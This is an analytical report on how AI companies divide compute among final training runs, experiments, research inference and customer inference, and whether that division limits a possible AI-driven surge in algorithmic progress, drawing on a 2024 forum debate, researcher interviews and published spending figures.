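# How the division of compute between experiments and inference limits a surge in AI research

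## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that build large AI models can improve them in two ways. They can train with more compute, which is the computing capacity of AI chips, measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. They can also find better methods, so that a model reaches the same capability with less compute. This improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress. Until recently only people did the research behind it, but AI systems now do part of it. In this report, "AI researcher" always means an AI system, and people who do the work are called human researchers. Unlike a human researcher, an AI researcher needs chips to reason and write code, as well as to run the experiments it designs.

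A company has a limited number of chips at any one time. Once AI systems do much of the research on AI, the pace of that research will therefore depend partly on how the company divides its chips between experiments and inference, and on whether its leaders will take chips from other work.

### From an idea to a larger model

Research on AI models is mostly empirical. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change of method will help, so they have to try it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it trained on easy passages before hard ones. Coming up with this idea takes little work, since it may come from an old paper or an odd result in last week's run. The researcher then writes a program that sorts the text by difficulty, adds it to the company's training software and checks for bugs, because a bug can easily make a good idea look bad.

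The researcher then tests the idea by training two small models that differ only in the order of their training text, and comparing how well they predict passages that neither was trained on. Interpreting the results takes judgement. Two runs of the same program differ slightly by chance, so a small gain may be noise. If the test fails, the researcher has to work out whether the idea was wrong or only the measure of difficulty.

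If the gain looks real, the researcher repeats the comparison on larger models, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The code hardly changes, but the compute required rises steeply. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the model's size and the amount of its data, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes about a hundred times the compute.

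Generating ideas, writing code and interpreting results thus take labour, which means either the working hours of human researchers or the compute that runs AI researchers. Trial runs and scaling up take separate compute, plus a little labour to monitor them. Researchers must also choose which experiments are worth running. Skill at this is called research taste, and a researcher who has it makes more progress with the same chips.

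### Four uses of compute

An AI company's compute goes mainly to four uses. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiment compute is used for trial runs and tests that inform research but do not produce a released model. The other two uses are forms of inference, which means running a model rather than training it. Research inference runs AI models that do research inside the company, and customer inference runs models for the company's paying and free users.

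Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object that the popular division of compute into training and inference hides most of what happens on the research side. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and trains models that it never releases. Synthetic data is hard to classify among these four uses. The compute used to generate it belongs with the experiments when a researcher is testing an idea, but is closer to a part of the final training run when the data goes into the released model.

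Running a model can count as either experiment compute or research inference, depending on its purpose. A company uses experiment compute when it runs a small trial model to see how well it learned, and research inference when it runs a coding model to write the trial's software.

All four uses draw on one stock of chips, though some chips suit some uses better than others. Companies with far less compute than the leaders find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A company with plenty of compute must still choose among these uses, on a larger scale. Using chips to serve customers can bring in revenue this month, while any return from using them for experiments comes through a later model.

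In this report, a surge means that AI researchers raise the rate of algorithmic progress several-fold. The forecaster Eli Lifland has used a threshold of about five times the rate in a hypothetical world with no AI newer than 2024. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability once a year, then at five times that pace they would halve it five times in a year, to about 3 percent of the starting amount.

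A surge in AI research does not have to feed on itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* deals with the more dramatic case in which it does. AI systems take over the research, their better algorithms make for better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. The essay treats such an explosion as possible and a shortage of compute as the best objection to it. The same objection applies to a surge of any size.

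### The exchange of December 2024

One version of the argument came out of a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI. In December 2024, Kaj Sotala asked, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* Many forum members expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within five years or less. Sotala had mostly seen them appeal to intuition or to what people inside AI companies believed. By contrast, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of AGI was either 23 or 92 years away, depending on how the question was worded.

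Nathan Helm-Burger, one of those who answered Sotala's question, believed that hardware and data would be more than enough given the right algorithms. He thought there were already hints from neuroscience about what those algorithms were, and that research sped up by AI would find them. He forecast that generally intelligent systems would progress as much between 2026 and 2027 as in all of history before 2026. He wrote that only social factors, such as a massively destructive war or an international pause on AI, could change these dates.

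What company leaders do with their chips, a more mundane social factor, came up elsewhere in the thread, in a dispute about which kinds of research AI systems could take over. Lifland had argued from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. He gave AI systems about even odds of mastering it by the end of 2025, and thought it plausible that within a few more years they would close the remaining gaps and bring about his fivefold speed-up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that such tasks are much more straightforward than inventing a new paradigm. If AGI needs new paradigms, near-future AI might automate the less important part of research but not the more important part. His example was belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of linked variables, which Judea Pearl devised in 1982. Byrnes remarked that nobody had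 been waiting for more compute to invent it, since one can do it on an abacus.

Helm-Burger doubted that so much invention was necessary. He thought published computer science and neuroscience were full of untested possibilities, which he called an innovation overhang. Automated researchers could work through it by combining existing ideas or by trying forgotten ones at the scale modern hardware allows. He sketched a benchmark for this work in which an AI system is given two papers and must find a plausible hypothesis that combines their assumptions, write the code, run the tests and report the results.

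Belief propagation fits this picture rather well. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out in the thread that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962 as a way to decode error-correcting codes. Neal had recognised in 1996 that Gallager's method and Pearl's were the same. Pearl's version was fourteen years old by then, and making the connection required reading rather than computing power.

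Most unexplored ideas, though, need to be tested. Helm-Burger granted that only a small share of the attempts might succeed, which would mean many trial runs for each success. So another participant asked him whether the bottleneck was programmer time or the cost of compute. He answered "both?"

### Helm-Burger's premises

The explanation took a few informal paragraphs. Put as numbered premises, it comes to this:

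1. A surge requires both research inference, to run the AI researchers, and experiment compute, to run the experiments they design. If a company raises only one of these, the other becomes the bottleneck.
2. Companies already ration the compute that human researchers get for experiments, and probably also the hours they may spend on novel work off the main path.
3. A surge therefore requires a shift of priorities at a high level, away from scaling current methods rapidly and shipping slightly better products as soon as possible.
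4. Anyone who thinks this shift will not happen should doubt the predicted speed-up.
5. As AI researchers grow more competent, people find it easier to trust them not to waste experiment compute.

The question to Helm-Burger contrasted programmer time with compute. But AI researchers' time also uses compute, so they draw on the same chips as the experiments. In a given week, let *D* be the number of experiments that the AI researchers can design and *R* the number that the chips set aside for experiments can run. In the strictest case, the company completes whichever number is smaller, min(*D*, *R*). Suppose both are 100. If the company runs ten times as many AI researchers, *D* rises to 1,000, but it still completes only 100 experiments. If it takes the chips for the new AI researchers from those set aside for experiments, *R* falls, and so does the number of completed experiments.

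Helm-Burger's wording also allows for a softer bottleneck, in which additional AI researchers still help somewhat because they pick better experiments or find ways to run them with less compute. The size of a possible surge depends heavily on how soft the bottleneck is.

Helm-Burger's evidence for rationing was that he recalled hearing about limits on experiment compute in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held with researchers he knew. The limit on working hours was Helm-Burger's own guess.

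The step from rationing to a shift in priorities also assumes, though he didn't say so, that the company cannot buy chips fast enough to avoid the tradeoff. If its stock grew fast enough, new chips could supply both the AI researchers and their experiments without taking any from the final training run or the customers. With a fixed stock, every additional chip-hour for research has to come from another use. A research team cannot order that transfer itself. It requires someone with authority over the whole budget, which is why the argument ends with the company's leaders.

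Trust in the AI researcher makes the shift easier. Anyone who gives it a large block of chips risks using them on experiments that aren't worth running, and that risk looks smaller as the AI researcher gets better. Helm-Burger qualified this point with "presumably" and did not discuss how leaders would tell that an AI researcher had become good enough.

None of this made him expect AGI to arrive late. Without the shift, he thought, scaling would probably still be producing gains, and the path to AGI would then be more direct than he or Byrnes expected. AGI would be far off only if both scaling and research on algorithms failed.

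### The rival view

The participant who had asked about the bottleneck disagreed, but was open to correction, since this was an impression from reading and from talking to people at AI companies. In this participant's view, most human researchers in the field can easily think of useful ways to spend all the compute available to them. Employing a researcher costs more in compute for experiments than in salary. The big companies also try to hire the best people and concentrate their resources on a few teams, instead of hiring everyone with basic competence. A company short of labour would probably hire much more freely, because each new researcher would put idle chips to use.

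The questioner concluded that compute limits progress much more than programming or research ability does, at least as of the end of 2024. On this view, the usual benchmarks are flawed because they measure only whether an AI system hits a target. When an experiment costs far more than the experimenter, the ability to succeed or fail cheaply is what matters. The questioner expected progress to come from scaling and plain experimentation, without any major new insights, but allowed that innovation would matter more if scaling stalled.

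Helm-Burger conceded much of this, including that researchers could probably make good use of all the compute they had. But he argued that how much they need depends on the kind of research. Testing how a minor tweak affects the company's current large model at full scale takes a lot of compute and little researcher time, while testing many novel ideas on much smaller models takes relatively little compute and a lot of researcher time. He also guessed that experiments received only a few percent of company compute, so leaders could multiply that amount if they were willing to give up training.

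Suppose a company acquires AI researchers that cost almost nothing to run but leaves its experiment budget unchanged. If the questioner is right, little changes, because the company was not short of ideas or code. If Helm-Burger is right, the company can gain something by running small, novel experiments, which a shortage of researcher time had limited, until they use up the chips its leaders have set aside for experiments.

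## The limits researchers meet on compute and working hours

Helm-Burger's second premise was that companies ration the compute human researchers get for experiments, and probably also the hours they spend on novel work. People inside the companies have described the compute rationing in some detail, but there is hardly any evidence of a limit on hours.

### The interview Helm-Burger recalled

Helm-Burger did not say which interview he meant, but it was probably a 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel's guests were Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, and Trenton Bricken, who worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

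Patel asked whether a thousand AI copies of the two men would set off an intelligence explosion. Douglas replied that compute would be an important constraint, because most AI companies were already "somewhat compute bound" and could always find more experiments to run. He compared the situation to biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Later he said that compute and the difficulty of knowing what to try each held the Gemini programme back more than engineering work did.

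Douglas guessed that ten times as many chips would make the programme go about five times as fast. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed, so the guess implies a figure of about 0.7, since 10 to the power 0.7 is roughly 5. The estimate was offhand and covered only one programme, but it implies a large gain from adding chips without adding staff.

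Patel then asked why a company so short of compute for experiments did not take more from its large training runs. Douglas said that every team working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has to balance the two. Large runs also provide information that small ones cannot, because a method that helps a small model may hurt a large one. A team that put too much compute into small experiments might end up favouring methods that stop working at scale. Moving chips out of large runs therefore harms research as well as the next product.

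Douglas described a general shortage, while Helm-Burger remembered limits on each researcher's allocation. Other accounts show more clearly how companies divide up the chips.

### Budgets, queues and rising scales

A reader commenting on an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that each research team at a top company gets a compute budget set in advance, and always queues enough experiments to keep its chips close to 100 percent busy. This comment is weak evidence on its own, but reporting on OpenAI also points to team budgets.

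OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this share. It got far less, through a regular compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Within a team, an idea usually has to succeed in small trials before it gets a large one. According to Douglas, researchers plot the results against model size and judge whether the trend will continue, though sometimes it does not. He said that many people have long lists of ideas and the hard part is deciding which to pursue with poor information.

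This selection is severe because larger trials need far more compute. Suppose a team tests at three model sizes, each ten times the last and trained on ten times as much text, and uses the same total compute at each size. For every trial at the largest size, it can run about 100 at the middle size and 10,000 at the smallest.

### Who decides which projects get chips

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and which lines of research grow in a lab of about 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). This includes ranking some 300 internal projects.

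Research also competes with products for compute. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a priority list that a hard compute budget forced on the company. The list had only two items at the top, a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems for users, and OpenAI did not have enough compute to support both at once. It had already shifted compute from Sora, its video generator, to another branch of its models.

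In a video that prompted Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research. By June 2026 he expected the shortage to last, and said at an event covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there would not be enough compute in the world to meet demand. Brockman has an interest in saying this, since OpenAI has to justify very large investments in data centres. Still, the decision about Sora shows that its leaders do move chips from one line of work to another.

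First-hand accounts of how Google DeepMind and Anthropic allot chips are harder to find. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described a different limit in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from fast inference to handling several languages, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah's team had plenty of ideas and mainly needed people to implement them, which meant more software engineering than before. Bricken said in 2024 that his team at Anthropic also had many ideas to test, and that a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck.

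### The guess about working hours

None of these people described a cap on the hours a researcher may spend on unusual ideas. When Patel pressed Douglas and Bricken on what limited their work, they mentioned compute, judgement and, for Bricken's team, engineers.

Some indirect evidence suggests pressure on novel work. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses how OpenAI protects fundamental research inside a product company. The topic suggests that Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, think such research needs protecting. Brockman's complaint about product demand is similar evidence. But both could be true even if OpenAI never counted anyone's hours.

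A company could get much the same result without such a rule. If an unusual project ranks too low to receive chips, the people on it will probably move to something that can run. The extra hours of work from AI researchers would not by themselves remove this obstacle, because their unusual projects would also have to rank high enough to receive chips.

### Two sets of interviews from 2024

Two interview studies from the same year examined more systematically what slows researchers down. In *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Only three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

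Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, but their descriptions suggested that this takes little time. Engineering and debugging take much more. One participant estimated that debugging took about 70 percent of coding time, counting everything after the program first fails as debugging. Another spent at least a month implementing different versions of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate the words in a passage to one another.

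Running experiments took significant work mainly for participants who worked at large scale. One of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulted the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work. Three of the eight participants thought a shortage of compute could hold back the automation of research even once AI systems were capable enough. They suggested that if AI systems doing research needed a lot of compute, companies might prefer to use their spare compute for experiments and scaling.

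The second study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, which gives 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

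Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that compute already limited experimentation, since there was a backlog of runs, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. The five differed widely on how much faster AI progress would become, and on how much could be gained by testing at smaller scales or allocating people and chips better.

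| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Speed-up of experiments from testing at smaller scales | Speed-up of a project from better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
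| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for the next three years' worth of progress, about 3 times for ten years' worth | "Massively" faster | Little |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 times for ten years' worth | 15 to 20% | 5% |

These are guesses about an imaginary situation by people the interviewers found through their professional networks. Forethought considers these people most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario supplied extra compute to run the AI copies, so inference did not reduce the compute available for experiments. Even so, none of the five interviewees thought 900 times the labour would speed up overall progress by more than 20 times. A company that had to run both inference and experiments on the same chips should expect a smaller speed-up.

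### Small tests and full-scale tests

Separating small experiments from large ones resolves some of the disagreement about bottlenecks. The people Forethought interviewed made this distinction, much as Helm-Burger had. They said coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments gain less, because researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at smaller scales.

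Suppose a team has 10,000 chip-hours and 200 hours of labour a week. Testing a minor change at full scale takes 5,000 chip-hours and 5 hours of labour, while testing a new idea on a small model takes 50 chip-hours and 40 hours of labour. If the team runs only full-scale tests, compute limits it to two a week, although it has enough labour for 40. If it runs only small-model tests, labour limits it to five a week, although it has enough compute for 200.

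With ten times the labour, the team would still complete only two full-scale tests a week, but it could complete 50 small tests instead of five. Those 50 tests would use only a quarter of its chips, so the team would need 40 times its original labour before small tests filled them all.

The numbers are invented, but they show how Douglas and Bricken could both be right about their own work. Douglas's programme was building a very large model and wanted chips, while Bricken's team was testing many ideas about how models work and wanted engineers. Compute still limits the gain from extra small tests, because each idea that succeeds on a small model becomes a candidate for a larger test. A team that runs ten times as many small tests may soon have more candidates than it has the compute to scale up.

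### How much waiting takes away

A simple calculation shows what waiting does to a researcher who codes faster. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, of which the researcher spends five writing the code and five waiting for the run. An AI tool then makes the coding ten times as fast. Coding now takes half a day and the run still takes five, so the experiment takes 5.5 days instead of ten. As a fraction of the original time this is 0.5 + 0.05, and output rises by a factor of

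1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

If coding takes half of researchers' time, reducing that time to zero would only double their output. In general, if coding takes a share *c* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

With 900 times the labour, coding would take almost no time, so nearly all the remaining project time would be spent waiting for runs. In the table, Researcher 1 expected a past project to go 1.5 times as fast, which leaves two thirds of its original length. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup, which leaves a tenth. Unless the extra labour also shortened the runs, the two must have had very different amounts of waiting in mind.

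One reply to the calculation is that researchers would reorganise their work. A researcher who codes ten times as fast has a strong reason to stop waiting for each run to finish before preparing the next. If the researcher always codes the next experiment while earlier ones run, only coding time limits how many they can start. They could start one every half day, which is 20 times the original output. Researchers already work partly like this. Douglas said they often want to pursue several lines of work in parallel, because results can be slow to arrive.

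But this reorganisation assumes that chips are available. Running 20 times as many experiments of the same size takes 20 times the compute. If the company's chips already run around the clock, the new experiments join the queue. Even the smaller factor of 1.8 requires spare chips, since it means 1.8 times as many runs. Suppose everyone at a company with fully used chips starts coding ten times as fast and submits each new run as soon as it is ready. The queue lengthens until the average wait has grown from five days to nine and a half, and each researcher is back to one experiment every ten days.

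To get more from fully used chips, researchers have to learn more from each chip-hour. Some of Forethought's interviewees thought that abundant AI labour could do this by watching runs constantly, stopping the unpromising ones early and catching subtle mistakes. One of them counted it as a bug to run an experiment and realise afterwards that the question was misguided. Avoiding such mistakes would save whole runs. If a team could get the same information from half the compute, it could double its output without new chips.

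### Full chips and the engineers nobody hired

Sceptics of a surge also point to selective hiring, as Helm-Burger's questioner did. AI companies could afford many more engineers, and the sceptics argue that if the companies choose not to hire them, more labour, human or artificial, would do little good.

Douglas raised the same puzzle about Google, asking why it wouldn't bring in hundreds or thousands of its nearly 200,000 employees if more people would speed up Gemini. Part of his answer was that compute and research taste limited the work more than engineering did. The commenter on ChinaTalk concluded more strictly that a new researcher speeds up progress only by having better ideas than the average researcher already there. That would be true if everyone received an equal share of the chips, but if a team ranks its experiments by promise, a newcomer's idea only has to be better than the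 weakest experiment the team would otherwise run.

A team can keep all its chips busy and still choose its experiments poorly. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed suspected that a small number of experiments provide most of the value, as in a power law. If so, labour that helps a team find more of those experiments could matter a lot even when every chip is busy. Another interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, which would leave little to gain. The size of a surge depends more on which of them is right about research taste than on whether the chips are busy.

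The hiring argument also has a weakness, because companies have other reasons not to hire thousands of engineers. People have to learn the code, divide up the work and check one another's changes. Douglas called bringing many more people into Gemini a very complex organisational problem, and one Forethought interviewee warned that adding engineers can even slow a project down. Automated researchers might avoid some of these problems. Douglas expected that a model able to take in a very large amount of text at once could join a project immediately, whereas a new colleague needs weeks. A company that turns down an ordinary engineer might still want an automated researcher that works ten times as fast, day and night.

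## Where the compute goes now and what a change of priorities could free

A research team that already uses all its chips can still get more if the company's leaders take them from other work. In the 2024 thread, Helm-Burger guessed that AI companies gave about 63 percent of their compute to training, 33 percent to inference and 4 percent to experiments. On those figures, a company that moved all its training compute to experiments would raise the share for experiments from 4 to 67 percent, or about 16 times as much.

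This multiple depends mostly on how small a share of the compute the experiments start with. If they have a share *e* and the company adds a share *f*, their compute grows by a factor of 1 + *f*/*e*. Helm-Burger's numbers give 1 + 63/4, or 16.75. If training had 4 percent and experiments 63, the factor would be 1 + 4/63, or about 1.06. His third and fourth premises, that a surge requires a high-level shift of priorities and is doubtful without one, are much weaker if experiments already get most of the compute.

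### OpenAI's budget for 2024

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Some early evidence comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. From these reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, about $5 billion of it on research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion on inference for customers. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its payments to cloud companies covered nearly all the compute it had.

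The R&D figure depends on a guess about accounting. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the 2024 cost of research compute $2 billion. The estimate combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

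Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Models usually come out some months after training, so it looked at those that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, whose final run probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour in rent. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, for example, the run would have cost about $375 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each final run and converted it to dollars. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the R&D budget.

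Any of these inputs could be far from the true figure. The investor documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread its research bill over four years, the R&D budget was $7 billion and final runs took 7 percent of it. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, final runs took about 12 percent. If all three inputs for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, that run alone would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

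OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, put in the same form as Helm-Burger's guess, was about 7 percent for final runs, 29 percent for customer inference and 64 percent for the rest of R&D. He was about right on inference. If by "training" he meant final runs, he was wrong to put nearly all the R&D compute there.

### Two companies that had to publish their spending

Like OpenAI in 2024, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Both had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of the final runs behind the models each company released. Final runs took 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

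To convert a training run into dollars, Denain and Wu divided its operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent. Chips do not reach their theoretical speed, so they assumed a utilisation rate of 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training. Suppose a run takes 10^25 operations on chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 25 percent utilisation it needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. Because the true utilisation and rent are uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

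MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 percent, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's share may be too high because its published R&D figure covers only the compute services it buys, not hardware it owns or leases.

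Denain and Wu also warn that spending differs from operations performed. Experiments involve failed jobs and idle time, while engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. If a final run gets twice as many operations out of each dollar, then 10 percent of the spending buys 18 percent of the operations. This matters little for a shift of priorities, because leaders would be moving chip-hours from one use to another, and spending is a fair measure of chip-hours.

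They expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because such companies can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so another leading company may divide its compute quite differently from OpenAI.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's spending on compute more than doubled in 2025, to about $16 billion, according to media reports used in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that R&D took roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year, down from nearly three quarters in 2024. Spending on R&D compute still grew, but customer inference grew about fourfold. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion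 on compute, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI does not control how these chips operate, so OpenAI's leaders could not give them to researchers.

Anthropic's figures are newer and come from the S-1 it filed in October 2026, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of this, and free access to its model Claude for at most another 7 percent. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's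 own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 51 percent.

The share of compute used for research rather than for serving customers fell at OpenAI in 2025 and rose at Anthropic over the following months. Neither company has published how much of its recent R&D compute went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates only Google DeepMind's total compute, which may have been about the same as OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

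### What giving up final runs and customers would free

OpenAI's 2024 budget shows how much compute Helm-Burger's pivot could free for research. OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other R&D compute. If it had ended every final run and given the chips to other research, that research would have had $5 billion of compute, or 1.11 times the actual amount. If OpenAI had also stopped serving customers, the total would have been $7 billion, or 1.56 times the actual amount.

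The table repeats this for the newer budgets. For these it assumes that final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute.

| Budget | Total compute | R&D compute | Other research compute if final runs end | If customer inference ends too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm-Burger's guess | 100% | 67% | 16.75 times | 25 times |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7 billion | $5 billion | 1.11 times | 1.56 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | About $8 billion | 1.11 times | 2.2 times |
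| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least $5.93 billion | 1.11 times | At most 1.7 times |

Even if final runs took as large a share as at MiniMax, ending them would give the rest of research only 1.29 times as much compute.

The effect on the speed of research would probably be smaller still. Douglas had guessed that ten times the chips would make Google's Gemini programme go five times as fast. On the same curve, Helm-Burger's figure of 16.75 times the chips would make it go seven times as fast, which would be a surge even without any AI researchers. On OpenAI's actual numbers, giving up every customer would provide only 1.56 times the chips and make research go about 1.4 times as fast, which is far too little for a surge.

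Annual totals hide some of the competition for chips, because a final training run is concentrated in a few months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Steady growth would put the number near 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training. A run on 40,000 to 100,000 chips would then have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. Leaders could give researchers a great deal of compute for a few months by postponing such a run, but they could not sustain that increase.

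This weakens the fourth premise. If a surge needs several times as much research compute, leaders cannot supply it by giving up products and final runs, so their refusal to do so is little reason to doubt the surge. A better reason to doubt it would be evidence that AI researchers cannot make good use of the compute research already has.

### The unknown division of the research budget

Only part of the $4.5 billion was available for testing new ideas, because it also paid for synthetic data, unreleased models and tests of whether known methods keep working at larger scales. How much went to new algorithmic ideas is unknown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that one of the biggest gaps in the evidence is how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiment compute and research inference, and they ask companies to publish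 these figures.

Helm-Burger's 4 percent could therefore be about right for a narrower kind of experiment. Suppose a tenth of the $4.5 billion went to testing new ideas. That would be $450 million, or about 6 percent of OpenAI's total compute. If research managers then moved half of the other $4.05 billion to such tests, new ideas would get 5.5 times as much compute, with no loss to customers or final runs. But if new ideas already received half of the $4.5 billion, managers could at most double that amount.

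So the most important shift may be within the research budget. People such as Chen, who ranks projects at OpenAI, might be able to make it without asking the rest of the company to give anything up. It would still have drawbacks. An unreleased model may be a failed candidate for the next product, and skipping larger tests carries the risk that Douglas described.

OpenAI seems to have made a somewhat similar shift before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each taken more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a new method. Companies had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that refines what a model can do. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to improve models' reasoning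 with more post-training, which let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the essay's illustration, $22 million of training with the new method achieves the same performance as $202 million without it.

Developing the method took many experiments. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably needed more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is correct, OpenAI moved away from scaling its current method because a new one could improve its product sooner. Helm-Burger's third premise treats research on new methods and shipping better products as competing goals, but here the two goals aligned for a while. Commercial pressure also limited how far OpenAI could scale the new method. With Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI likely lacked the time and experiment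 compute to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

### A hundredfold rise in coding inference

In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute runs models that write and test code for OpenAI's own staff, so most of it is probably research inference.

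A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so coding inference must have started at 1 percent or less of research compute. It probably started far lower, since OpenAI kept training models and running experiments. If coding inference took 10 percent of research compute in July, for example, it had taken 0.1 percent in January. OpenAI gives neither figure. It also warns that such adoption metrics do not measure research progress on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* repeats the claim and calls OpenAI's numbers predictably rosy, but adds no independent check.

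According to the same announcement, OpenAI's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. That is hard to reconcile with the previous figure. If both figures cover the same work and research compute did not shrink, each token must have taken at least 4.5 times as much compute as before. Larger models might explain some of this increase. But the two figures may cover different work, since people in sales and finance at OpenAI also use agents.

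Even a modest share of the research budget would now buy a lot of compute. If OpenAI spends half of its planned $50 billion on R&D in 2026, each percentage point of that budget is worth $250 million a year. Ten points would cost $2.5 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all customer inference in 2024. Unless the research budget grows, that compute comes out of experiments and training, so the lab would have to decide how best to divide its chips between AI researchers and the experiments they design.

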